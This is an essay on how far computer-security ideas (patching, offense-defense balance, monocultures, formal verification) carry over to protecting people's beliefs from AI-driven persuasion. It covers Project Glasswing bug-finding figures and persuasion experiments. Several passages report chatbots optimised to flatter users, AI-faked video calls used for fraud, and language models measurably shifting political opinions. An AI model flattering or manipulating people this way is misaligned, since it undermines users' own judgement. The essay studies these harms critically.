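# Defending Minds and Defending Computers: Which Security Lessons Transfer to AI Persuasion

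## Attacks on software and attacks on minds

Computer security protects computers and their data from people who want to make the machines do things their owners would not allow. Cognitive security is a younger, less clearly defined field that aims to protect people's beliefs and decisions from manipulation. For about thirty years, people worried about deception have borrowed ideas from computer security, and they do so more often now that AI systems are themselves strong persuaders.

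Much of what computer defenders do well depends on being able to change the system under attack. They find the fault, rewrite the code and send the new version to every machine. Nobody can do that to a human being, which is an obvious weakness in the comparison between software and minds. But some other computer defences leave the system as it is and change what reaches it or what a successful deception can achieve. The main question about any plan to protect minds the way engineers protect computers is therefore which defences require changing the system itself.

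### The vocabulary

Around the year 2000, many websites ran on Internet Information Server, a Microsoft program that sends out web pages on request. It was supposed to serve files only from one public folder, so it searched each requested address for the characters that mean "go up a folder". But it ran this search before it had finished decoding the address. An attacker could write those characters in an unusual form of Unicode, the standard that gives every letter and symbol a number. The address then passed the search, decoded into a path outside the public folder, and let the attacker run commands on the machine. *Cognitive Hacking* (Cybenko, Giani and Thompson, 2003) uses this attack as its example of one that needs no help from a human user.

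The badly ordered check is a *vulnerability*, a property of a system that lets an attacker make it do what its owner would not want. The specially written address is an *exploit*, a method for using a vulnerability. Microsoft's correction was a *patch*, a change to the defended system that removes a vulnerability and can be copied to every instance. The server's *attack surface* is every point where an attacker can reach it, including web requests and the administrator's login. *Offense-defense balance* is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. Here the attacker needed one line of text, while the defender needed to install one download on every server.

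Most of these terms have a proposed counterpart in people. The Cognitive Attack Taxonomy, an online catalogue of manipulation methods, treats a cognitive vulnerability more as a potential for misuse than as a weakness. Its standard example is the norm of reciprocity, the feeling that one should return a favour. Human cooperation relies heavily on this norm, but a salesman can take advantage of it by giving someone a small gift before asking for a large order. The gift is one exploit, and the "door in the face" trick is another. In that trick, someone makes a huge request, expects a refusal, and then makes the modest request they wanted all along. The apparent concession makes the target feel that they owe one in return.

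The catalogue also includes an analysis of an ordinary scam text message. The scammer poses as the target's bank and warns that it will soon lock the account because of a negative balance. The short deadline exploits the target's dislike of losses. Sending messages that falsely appear to come from a trusted sender is *phishing*, a form of *social engineering*, which means deceiving a person to get into a system or obtain money.

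A person's attack surface includes everything they see, hear and read. K. Melton, writing as cptkj in *Intro to Reality Pentesting*, adds everything a person gives off, since an attacker can clone someone's voice from a recording and use it to fool somebody else. The offense-defense balance for minds depends partly on how persuasive AI is, which experiments have begun to measure.

"Patch" is the software term with no good counterpart in human minds. Melton, who otherwise relies heavily on the software metaphor, concedes that it misleads here. Correcting a person's responses means changing their habits, reading, reflexes and company, and nobody can order those changes. A deeper difficulty is that, according to the taxonomy, a cognitive system usually stops working if its vulnerabilities are removed. A person with no sense of reciprocity couldn't be manipulated with free gifts, but would have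 trouble keeping friends. Software also has useful features that attackers can exploit. Ransomware uses a computer's own ability to encrypt files against its owner, and no one proposes to abolish encryption. But an engineer can restrict which programs may use it and copy that restriction to a million machines.

### From semantic attacks to cognitive security

The comparison began with attacks on machines. In *The Mesh and the Net*, the defence analyst Martin Libicki (1994) sorted attacks on networks into three kinds. Physical attacks target the wires and electronics, syntactic attacks target the operating logic, and semantic attacks insert false statements that the network treats as true. He listed them in descending order of apparent risk but added that the real order might be the reverse.

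The victims of Libicki's semantic attacks were mostly programs. In one scenario, a flood of invented case reports causes a medical network to treat a drug as improved and recommend prescribing it more. In another, automated loan officers receive so many fake requests involving an obscure bank that they relax their rules, and a front for arms dealers gets real money. Elsewhere in the book, Libicki predicted that anyone with a good machine could fake a video of a leader telling his people to give in. He expected people to become cynical as a result and trust only their own circle.

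Six years later, *The Third Wave of Network Attacks*, by the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2000), kept Libicki's three classes but made people the main target of semantic attacks. Schneier's example was a hoax about the technology company Emulex. On 25 August 2000, Internet Wire, a distributor of press releases, received a forged e-mail saying that Emulex's chief executive had resigned and that its earnings would be restated. Internet Wire published the news without checking it, and news services repeated it. Emulex's share price fell from $113 to $43, wiping out about $2.5 billion of market value for a few hours.

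"Only amateurs attack machines; professionals target people," Schneier concluded, adding that digital signatures and authentication would not be enough. His example doesn't quite fit this conclusion. The attack worked because a company did not confirm who had written to it, and a phone call to Emulex would have stopped it without changing any investor's mind. Schneier also noted that people with preprogrammed sell orders lost the most, so automated trading contributed to the harm.

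Cases like this were named "cognitive hacking" in 2002, and Cybenko and colleagues developed the idea at length the following year. They distinguish autonomous attacks, which take place entirely within computers, from cognitive attacks, which succeed only if a person changes their behaviour. The usual definition of computer security covers unauthorised disclosure, alteration and withholding of information. It doesn't cover a lie on a website, where every computer may be working as designed. They also acknowledged problems with the idea, since education manages perceptions too and the line between advertising and a stock swindle is hard to draw.

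The current term, "cognitive security", has no settled meaning. Allred, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems*, found that most writers use it, often in a military setting, to mean protecting human thinking from manipulation, while a few use it to mean applying cognitive processes to the protection of computers. They quote a 2025 definition by Ask and colleagues, who describe it as a state in which trusted boundaries guard "cognitive assets" against all unauthorised influence. *Defining Comprehensive Cognitive Security in the Digital Era* requires that malign influence be incapable of altering human cognition, a standard that probably no one meets. AI safety researchers in 2026 have also used the phrase to mean people's ability to keep control over their own beliefs and actions. Allred, Richardson and colleagues (2026),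 in *Behavioral Outcomes of Human Cognitive Security within an Integrative Modeling Framework*, instead define it in terms of truth, as the degree to which people use true and constructive information, over other information, to reach judgements and decisions in line with the truth.

These definitions use different standards, and each has a weakness. "Unauthorised" makes sense for a file, because an administrator has decided who may open it, but nobody decides who may influence a voter. "Control" is hard to apply because parents, friends and advertisers have always helped shape what people believe. The truth standard avoids both problems and lends itself to measurement, but it gives little help with values, where there may be no truth to compare a person's views against.

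The related military term, "cognitive warfare", is no better defined. *Ontological Foundations of Cognitive Warfare* (Korobeynikov, Davydiuk and Mokhor, 2026) reports that a NATO command defines it as activities that affect attitudes and behaviour by acting on people's cognition to gain an advantage. Critics complain that this definition covers almost any attempt to influence anyone. In the defence act for 2026, the US Congress ordered the Department of War to produce its own definition, according to *Defining Cognitive Warfare* (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

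Melton's essay takes the software comparison furthest. It describes five layers: the senses; a "NeuroCompiler" that interprets sensory input before the person is aware of it; a "Mind Kernel" that holds beliefs, memories and identity; a "Mesh" of groups; and a "Cultural Substrate" of shared assumptions. The NeuroCompiler is fast and can trigger behaviour directly, without deliberate thought, and Melton argues that many exploits depend on this shortcut. Schneier (2026) called the model compelling in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Security*, but one of his readers pointed out that Melton is not a neurologist, and another wrote that the computer-brain metaphor was "doing a lot of unpaid labor". These criticisms are reasonable, because the layers are a way of arranging examples and nobody has tested them as an account of the brain.

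### Actions, beliefs and values

Much of this writing fails to distinguish three things that an attacker may want to change: what a person does in one moment, such as clicking a link or approving a payment; what the person believes; and what the person values. Each can change without the others. In one experiment that Allred and colleagues review, people shared 16% of the headlines they had identified as false. Older adults are better than younger ones at spotting false news but more likely to share it, and nobody has fully explained why. In a computer model by the same group, a simulated person shares a story they think is false once the social reward for posting outweighs the penalty for being wrong. People could therefore keep sharing a good deal of false news even if a campaign corrected everyone's beliefs.

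A brief false belief can also do lasting harm. A thief needs the victim to believe a falsehood only for the few minutes a transfer takes. The false belief about Emulex was gone by the end of the day, when the shares closed near their opening price, but the recovery did not help people who had sold at the bottom.

Values are even further from software than factual beliefs are. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, has separate criteria for "reality distortion", such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or inventing statistics, and "value judgment distortion", where the chatbot gives moral verdicts or tells users what to prioritise instead of helping them clarify their own values. Korobeynikov and colleagues similarly distinguish a society's shared standards of truth, its priorities among values, and its group identity. They argue that damage to one can spread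 to the others, though this is still theoretical.

A defender's options depend on whether an attack targets a person's actions, beliefs or values. A bank can hold a suspicious payment for a day, and evidence can sometimes correct a false belief. But a shift in values cannot be checked against facts, and the person who holds the new values will usually endorse them.

### Hard cases

*Persuasion* is any attempt to change a belief or choice through communication, including good arguments. *Manipulation* is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it. The distinction is often hard to apply.

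A burglar alarm advert that shows a real break-in and correct crime figures works by fear, even though every statement in it is true. True information can do harm: researchers speak of malinformation, which is true information used as a weapon, and of paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. Allred and colleagues therefore ask for information to be constructive as well as true. Whether the advert meets that standard depends on who is watching. It informs viewers on a street with a burglary every week, where the fear is about right, but exploits a nervous viewer in a village that has not had a break-in for ten years. Inspecting the message alone cannot show which it is doing, so it is hard to filter persuasion the way software filters malicious files. The Cognitive Attack Taxonomy offers a simpler test, by which a threat actor is anyone not completely open about their intentions,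 but that definition includes most salespeople and everyone who has planned a surprise party.

Suppose that a hostile government publishes an accurate, well-reasoned article arguing that its enemy's war is going badly. A security engineer would refuse a program from that source, however good the code, and lose little by doing so, but a reader who refuses the article's argument misses something true. The article fits NATO's wording for cognitive warfare and presumably counts as unauthorised influence, yet by the truth standard it makes a reader who believes it more secure. The truth standard seems the better guide here, although an enemy can still mislead readers with sound arguments by choosing which true things to tell them.

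The flattering chatbot has no attacker behind it. Vincent Ginis, a professor of mathematics, physics and AI in Brussels, and Sam Klein, a co-founder of Public AI, called this "social engineering without intent" in the Belgian newspaper De Standaard in 2026. They described systems that developers have optimised to be agreeable, which tell users what they want to hear and rarely challenge them. Recommendation systems pose a related problem, since over billions of interactions they learn what holds attention, and what holds attention gradually shapes belief.

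"Vulnerability" and "exploit" still fit these cases, because training has produced behavior that takes advantage of people's liking for praise. "Attacker" fits only if it is broadened to include any process that keeps whatever succeeds. But these cases have no adversary to deter or arrest, so they start to look more like defective products than burglaries.

### What a mind is for

Ginis and Klein also raise a serious difficulty with their comparison. Software has an intended function and human cognition does not, so it is far less clear what counts as exploitation of a mind and what counts as legitimate persuasion. The point has roots in computer security. According to Cybenko and colleagues, Carl Landwehr argued in 1981 that it is meaningless to ask whether a particular computer is secure without a precise definition of security. The web server's designers had supplied one by putting everything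 outside the public folder off limits, so handing over a file from elsewhere was a fault, whoever asked for it, but there is no comparable definition of which changes of mind are faults.

Evolution does not supply one either. The Cognitive Attack Taxonomy defines hacking as using something in ways not originally intended, and gives the example of skateboarding as a hack of the human ability to balance on two feet. By that definition, reading is a hack of eyesight. Unintended use is common in human life, and most of it is welcome. The problem is practical as well as philosophical, because anyone who builds the shared registry of manipulation techniques that Ginis and Klein propose will have to decide whether to include ordinary advertising.

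They also worry that victims may not realise they have been attacked. When money disappears the loss is obvious, but when a belief shifts people tend to justify the change afterwards, if they notice it at all. Melton similarly observes that minds have no audit log, the record a computer keeps of who changed what. ComplexDiscovery's *Invisible by Design*, summarising the paper by Korobeynikov and colleagues, makes the stronger claim that cyber intrusions are eventually discovered, while cognitive attacks are invisible by nature.

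That claim is overstated for both computers and minds. Some intrusions stay hidden for years, and the Emulex investors learned of the hoax the same day. The claim is also risky to rely on, because an attack that leaves no trace is hard to tell from an ordinary change of mind. Effects that no individual can see may still appear when researchers compare groups. If they show a message to a random half of their participants and beliefs in that half shift relative to the other half, the message caused the shift, whatever reasons the participants give.

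Some attacks on people can be recognized without a specification of what minds are for. In 2024 an employee of the engineering consultancy Arup in Hong Kong joined a video conference in which every other participant was an AI-generated fake, and the company lost $25 million. This was an attack because the money was Arup's, the colleagues on the screen were impersonated, and the employee would have refused to send the money had they known. Theft and impersonation are judged by facts about property and identity, which lie outside the mind and are mostly recorded.

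The employee's likely refusal also suggests a rough substitute for a specification, which is to ask whether the person would stand by what they did or came to believe if they learned who was behind the message and how it worked. The reader of the enemy's accurate article might well do so. The test is weaker for beliefs than for actions, and it mostly fails for values, because the person would be judging with the same values that the influence produced. Much political persuasion is hard to judge by this test, and people will go on disagreeing about it. The test gives a clear answer for a fraudulent payment, which is also easier to defend against. Arup could set a rule about who must confirm a large transfer and through what channel, and the rule would protect its money even if an employee believed every face on the screen was real.

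## What patching does for the defender

A payment rule like the one Arup needed leaves the employee unchanged, whereas software companies usually start by patching the software under attack. How much a patch helps depends on how quickly it reaches people's machines and what attackers do in the meantime.

### The patch cycle

The cycle starts when somebody discovers that a program does something it shouldn't. An engineer then reproduces the fault on demand, because otherwise nobody could show that a fix had removed it. For Microsoft's web server, this meant sending the oddly encoded address to a test machine and getting back a file from outside the public folder.

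The engineer then fixes the flaw. For the web server, the natural fix was to decode the whole address before searching it. The engineer also adds the malicious address to the program's regression tests, which run automatically whenever anyone edits the program and warn a later programmer who accidentally brings the flaw back. The company then signs the update by attaching a code that only the holder of its secret key can produce but any computer can check. Without the signature, an attacker could send out malicious software disguised as the patch. Finally, the owner of each machine installs the update, or the machine installs it automatically.

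Outsiders who find a flaw normally tell the software's maker privately first. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on an AI bug-finding programme, the industry convention is to publish the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner. The wait gives users time to install the fix before attackers learn what it repairs.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains why patching usually works well. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch fully resolves the problem, and automatic updates deliver it to users. A fix to a website takes effect at once. Patching is strong because the fix is complete, testable, easy to copy and lasting, whereas fixes for minds are worse in all four respects.

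A complete fix works every time, so once Microsoft had corrected the server, the malicious address always failed. Someone who has learned to distrust urgent texts from the bank may still answer one when tired, or miss the same trick in a text from the tax office. As with reciprocity, completely fixing a human vulnerability may also be undesirable. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used AI speech to fake a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The criminals exploited the fact that people treat a familiar voice as strong evidence of who is speaking, although people are nearly always right to do so.

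Software engineers can easily test a patch by attacking two identical machines, one with the patch and one without, then wiping both and starting again. Researchers can't reset a person's memory, so someone who gets a second fake text remembers the first. They can compare a trained group with an untrained one, but the result is an average, which doesn't show which members of the trained group are safe.

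Copying a patch to another million machines costs almost nothing. A public warning also reaches a million people cheaply, but some won't listen, and the rest have to turn it into a habit. A patch also stays in place once installed, while people can forget what they learned. Someone who lost money to a phone scam may stay wary for life, but someone who sat through a training video probably won't.

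### A race to find the flaw

A small model with invented numbers illustrates roughly how much these properties help the defender. Suppose a program contains a flaw that attackers find at rate *a* per year and defenders at rate *d*, with each side searching independently. Once defenders find it, writing and installing the fix takes time *t*.

Defenders get there first with probability d/(a+d). They then have to hope that attackers don't find the flaw during the delay, which has probability e^(−at). The system escapes only if both things happen, so the chance that attackers exploit the flaw while it is open is

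1 − (d/(a+d)) · e^(−at)

If *a* is 1 and *d* is 3, attackers working alone would need a year on average, and defenders four months. With an instant fix, attackers win 25% of the time. A three-month delay raises their chance to about 42%. If no fix ever comes, their chance is 100%, however good the defenders are at finding flaws. Pessimists about human minds think people are in this last position.

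The 100% is the chance that attackers find the flaw eventually. The chance that they find it within the first year would be only 63%. Both figures refer to at least one success somewhere, not to everyone falling for the same trick.

The model overstates how well patching protects software because it holds the attackers' rate, *a*, constant. Publishing a patch can raise that rate, since attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. If publication raised it to 12 a year, a three-month delay would give them a 96% chance.

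### The case that minds favour the attacker

The pessimist's argument has four premises:

1. Attackers keep finding methods of manipulating people, and AI helps them find more.
2. A method stays usable until somebody removes the weakness that it exploits.
3. Removing a weakness from people's minds is usually too slow, too expensive or too harmful to be worth doing.
4. Extra spending therefore helps attackers more than defenders, because attackers can use whatever they discover and defenders mostly can't.

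If all four hold, the offense-defense balance for minds favours the attacker, and better tools on both sides make matters worse.

Shevlane and Dafoe provide most of the support for the claim that removing vulnerabilities is impractical. They argue that digital systems are generally the easiest to patch at scale, while physical and social systems are often much harder to change. AI is especially likely to interfere with social systems because it can replace a human on the telephone, in email or in online banking. The vulnerability may then be an ordinary way of organising social life. Warning everyone to distrust false messages may lead them to distrust true ones as well.

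Shevlane and Dafoe also give an example that involves no psychology. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-keyed system, and new locks can't be sent over the internet as software patches can. The same difficulty arises wherever a weakness is part of something useful and nobody can reach all the copies from one place, and both are true of minds. But they say only that social vulnerabilities are harder to patch on average, and that some technical, institutional or behavioural remedy will exist in many cases.

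Support for the premise about spending comes from *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, in which Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modeled what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. One of their models concerns zero days, flaws that a program's makers and users don't yet know about. Suppose a program has ten flaws and each side finds some of them at random. Attackers can use only the flaws that defenders missed. If each side finds two, attackers have 1.6 usable flaws on average. If each finds five, the average rises to 2.5. At eight each it is back to 1.6, and at ten each it is zero, because defenders have found every flaw.

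Growth therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together guarantee this pattern. The first is that defenders can stop attacks at any weak point they fully cover. The second is that with enough investment they can cover every weak point, and the third is that at some lower level of investment attackers can find gaps. The fourth is that an attack fails overall if it fails at every point, but has some success if it succeeds at any. In software, defenders reach full coverage only if they find flaws faster than programmers add new ones.

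Garfinkel and Dafoe left social engineering to future work, so applying their conditions to minds is an extrapolation. Minds seem to fail the first two. A defender who understands reciprocity can still be manipulated through it, and no defender has the resources to cover every message that might exploit it. A better comparison may be their example of missiles fired at a ship, where each interceptor sometimes misses and the defender cannot cover the whole sky. If each of 100 missiles meets one interceptor that works half the time, 50 get through on average. With 1,000 on each side, 500 do. Warnings and training, which make deception less likely to succeed but don't remove the weakness, might scale in the same way.

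This suggests that attackers win, but doesn't establish it. The four conditions are sufficient for growth to favour defenders in the end, but Garfinkel and Dafoe say they are not necessary.

### How well the premises hold

The argument compares minds with promptly patched software, but a lot of software is patched slowly. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) describes a report by the rating agency Moody's, which found that organisations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit. That is very close to the three-month delay in the model. *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports data from the security company Detectify on 1,293 firms, where between 86% and 97% of open critical and high-severity flaws had been there for more than 90 days. Those percentages exaggerate the typical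 delay, because flaws that firms fix quickly drop out of the count.

Evidence on how fast attackers move seems to conflict. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). But *The vulnerability that gets you is eight months old* (Heaton, 2026) found a median gap of 242 days between publication and confirmed exploitation for 1,732 flaws in a US government catalogue of confirmed attacks. The gap was zero or less for about 13% of the flaws and more than a year for 45%.

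Part of the difference comes from the catalogue, which dates only from 2021, so any much older flaw in it automatically shows a long gap. Official confirmation can also come well after the first attack. Rapid7's figure is probably the better guide to how quickly attackers now react to news. Heaton's shows how long an old flaw remains worth attacking, which it does only because many owners never install the patch. For those machines, *t* is effectively infinite, as the pessimist says it is for people.

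Attackers also ignore most flaws. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) found that real attacks concentrate in a small, high-impact subset. So for most flaws *a* is close to zero, and a late patch does little or no harm. If manipulation is similarly concentrated, protecting people against a few common methods would prevent much of it.

People do learn, so the claim that minds never get a fix is also too strong. Suppose a lesson arrives within three months and works on half the population. In the model, the eventual chance of exploitation is then 42% for the people it protects and 100% for everyone else, or 71% on average. That is much worse than for software but better than with no lesson. How many people a real lesson protects, and for how long, is an empirical question.

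The most serious objection is that defenders who can't change a mind can still change what surrounds it. For a rule about confirming payments, *t* is only the time needed to write the rule and get people to follow it. Anthropic gives an example from a bank in its bug-finding programme. An attacker took over a customer's email account and made spoofed phone calls, and an AI model helped the bank detect and stop the resulting $1.5 million transfer without anyone having to become harder to fool.

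Computer defenders rely on such measures too. Anthropic advises them to require more than one proof of identity at login and to keep thorough logs, since these steps help even when a patch arrives late. The pessimist is in effect comparing computers that have all their defences with people who have none. But this reply works much better for actions than for beliefs, because a voter doesn't need anyone's approval to believe something.

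### AI and the software race in 2026

Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron warned in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) that defenders could no longer count on having time to patch after a flaw becomes known. Consistent with that warning, Rapid7 found that attackers exploited high-severity flaws within three days on average in the third quarter of 2026. Yet AI appeared in only 8% of the incidents Rapid7 tracked (Townsend, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*, 2026). Either most of the speed has other causes, or investigators have difficulty detecting attackers' use of AI.

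AI has helped defenders find flaws faster. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, to secure their own software. By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

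The race model shows why this is only partly good news. Attackers will get similar tools, so suppose both sides become ten times faster at finding flaws. With an instant fix, the attackers' chance stays at 25%. With a three-month delay, it rises from 42% to 94%, because attackers have plenty of time to find the flaw while defenders are still installing the patch. To get back to 42%, defenders would have to cut the delay to about nine days.

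So far, patching has lagged far behind discovery in open-source software, the freely shared code on which much of the internet depends. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about one in eight. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports only 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings, with just 15 of those fixes added since early September. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 217 are findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every case where maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. Neither figure includes repairs that partners such as Microsoft make to their own products. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its tone.

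By either count, far more flaws have been found than fixed. In June, Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the small number of patches strange and complained that Anthropic was withholding the details. The number is probably small because someone has to confirm each report, judge how serious it is and write a repair that breaks nothing else. In October, Anthropic said that it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Some reports are also wrong. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 of them and concluded that 19 described no vulnerability.

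Gascón (2026) writes in *Newsletter #017* that unpaid volunteers do most of the security patching for JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages. The foundation that coordinates security notices for many JavaScript projects stopped all such work for almost three weeks in the autumn so the volunteers could rest. Firms that repair their own code move much faster. Customers of an Anthropic scanning tool patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the tool's first three weeks.

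Delay matters more if different searchers tend to find the same flaws. Between early September and early November, the number of Glasswing findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. VulnCheck takes this to mean that other people are finding and fixing the flaws while the reports wait. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, such overlap helps the defender because attackers lose the advantage of a flaw that defenders also know about. This assumes that defenders repair the flaws they find. When a report waits for months, overlap means that an attacker with a similar tool may well find the same flaw before it is fixed.

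For now, AI has made software security a little more like the pessimist's picture of the mind, with a growing number of known weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet. But the delays in fixing software come from a shortage of skilled people's time, which money and better tools can relieve. Schneier, Adkins and Evron imagine AI eventually finding and repairing flaws before a program goes into use, though they call this speculation.

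### Proof instead of patching

Another approach is to eliminate flaws in advance, so that defenders don't have to patch them before attackers exploit them. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, with a computer checking every step. It used to take experts years for a single program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude, working with staff and methods from the verification company Theorem, had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of ready-made code that other programs use.

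*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes work that began with fuzz testing, in which a computer feeds a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs and waits for a crash. Fuzz testing can miss an input that causes a crash, but a proof covers every input. Claude therefore proved that the test programs would finish without a crash or memory error on any input. In the process, it found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

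The guarantee applies only to 239 entry points, to inputs under 64 megabytes, and to a mathematical model of one kind of chip and operating system, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). It also covers only the property that somebody chose to prove. Microsoft's old web server handed over private files without crashing, so it would have passed a no-crash test. To rule that out, engineers would have had to state and prove that the server never sends a file from outside the public folder.

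Within those limits, a proof rules out a whole class of flaws in advance, which no patch can do, so the speed of the attackers no longer matters for that class. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that if AI makes such proofs easy to produce, security may stop depending on the race to patch. Galois sells formal verification, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the 123 libraries make it much more believable than it was a year earlier.

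If proving that software meets its specification becomes common, the gap between how well we can defend computers and how well we can defend minds will widen. A proof needs a specification and a fixed description of how the system works, and nobody has either for a person. People could still get some of the benefit through the machines around them. For example, a bank could prove that its payment software never sends a transfer above a certain sum without two approvals. A caller who fooled one approver would then still be unable to get the money sent without the other's approval.

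## Whether one attack works on everyone

A second approver protects a bank only if the trick that fools one approver doesn't fool both. Computer engineers face the same problem when systems are so alike that one exploit works on all of them, and they call such a population a *monoculture*. If human minds are a monoculture, a method that persuades one person will persuade nearly everyone, but if they differ enough, the attacker has to start again with each target.

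### The argument about Windows

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that Microsoft's dominance was itself a security risk. By one estimate, Windows had 94% of the American consumer market in 2002. The paper's main concern was worms, programs that break into one computer and use it to attack the next. Worms such as Slammer spread fast because the next computer was nearly always like the last. Spare computers help when machines break down at random, but a worm that infects one computer will also infect a spare with the same flaw. The paper therefore proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry.

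As a hypothetical example, suppose each of 1,000 systems has an independent 5% chance of containing a flaw that attackers can exploit. About 50 systems will fall, and the number will almost always be between 30 and 70. If all 1,000 instead share one design, which has a 5% chance of containing the flaw, the average is still 50, but there is a 95% chance that none fall and a 5% chance that all of them do.

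The proposed cap would split the 1,000 systems evenly between two designs. If the designs' flaws are independent, the chance of losing every system drops from 5% to 0.25%, but the chance of losing at least half rises from 5% to 9.75%. A country might accept more frequent serious failures to make total collapse much less likely. A company that could be ruined by a single break-in would do better with one design.

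This explains much of the disagreement that followed. InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* reported the objections of Michael Gartenberg, an analyst who advised businesses. He said other systems also have flaws, noting that 16 of the 29 advisories a leading security centre had issued the year before involved Linux, the free rival to Windows, or other open-source products. He added that popularity attracts attackers, citing the regular virus trouble Macintosh users had when Apple's market share was higher.

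Neither point refutes Geer and colleagues' argument. They worried less about the average number of flaws than about everything failing at once, and Geer said a world running only Linux would be just as bad. If attackers prefer popular systems because one exploit reaches more victims, splitting the market also reduces their reward. But Gartenberg was right that a firm running several systems has to pay to secure them all.

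Dave Aucsmith made a similar point about cost in his exchange with Geer, *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003). He wrote that an airline does not buy many kinds of aircraft just to guard against a design defect grounding one of them. He also observed that living things, whose variety helps protect them from disease, share most of their basic biochemistry.

### Making identical programs differ

Software makers found a way to get some of the benefits of diversity without running several systems. Many exploits feed a program more data than it has room for, so the excess overwrites nearby memory and makes the program run instructions the attacker chose. The attacker has to know the address of those instructions, so if it is the same in every copy of the program, one exploit works on every copy.

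Modern operating systems therefore shuffle a program's layout in memory, a technique called address space layout randomisation. With 65,536 possible positions, a blind guess is almost always wrong, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program. The user notices no difference. Shuffling doesn't remove the flaw, though, and an attacker who gets the program to reveal one address can often work out others. It also doesn't protect against flaws that don't depend on memory addresses, such as the badly ordered check in Microsoft's old web server.

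Upbringing, language and experience give each person different beliefs. If this variation protects people the way shuffling protects programs, an attacker should gain a great deal from learning about a particular target.

### What people have in common

Aucsmith's remark about biochemistry fits people fairly well. Their beliefs vary widely, but their perception and memory work in much the same way, so a good visual illusion fools almost everyone.

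Some evidence comes from adversarial images, which have small, calculated changes that make an image-recognition program mislabel them. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed people such images for less than a tenth of a second. The changes, designed to fool machines, also pushed people towards the wrong answer.

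In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two altered versions of one picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People could look for as long as they liked. They chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

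These changes worked without any knowledge of the person looking, so they are a little like an exploit that transfers from one system to another. But they only slightly biased people's answers in a forced choice, which is far from making someone see a cat that isn't there and even further from changing a belief.

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are hard to fool. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) summarises his case that most propaganda and advertising campaigns have achieved little, because people doubt claims that conflict with what they already think or that come from unfamiliar sources. The psychological theory behind this, "epistemic vigilance", holds that people look for reasons to doubt a message as they take it in, such as hesitation, a hidden motive or a poor fit with what they know.

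Mercier's evidence is stronger against the idea that people are gullible than against the idea that they share the same weaknesses. If everyone relies on the same warning signs, a source that shows none of them could get past everyone's vigilance. Maynard suggests that AI may be such a source. A person needs knowledge and effort to give fluent, attentive answers, so such answers are some evidence of competence and goodwill, but a language model produces them easily. The model also has no obvious stake in what the listener believes. Maynard offers this as a hypothesis, and he notes that people have learned much of their vigilance, so they may learn to doubt AI as they learned to doubt advertising.

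*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes an experiment that gives the idea some support. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that their partner was a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people in pilot studies had described an AI's opinions as fixed, which would make arguing with one pointless. This is a plausible shared weakness, but few people care deeply about when to exercise, and the effect may be weaker for opinions they hold strongly.

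### What AI persuasion achieves

Political opinions are a harder test. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model trying to change their view, and then rated the statement again. Opinion moved by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no such conversation. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start.

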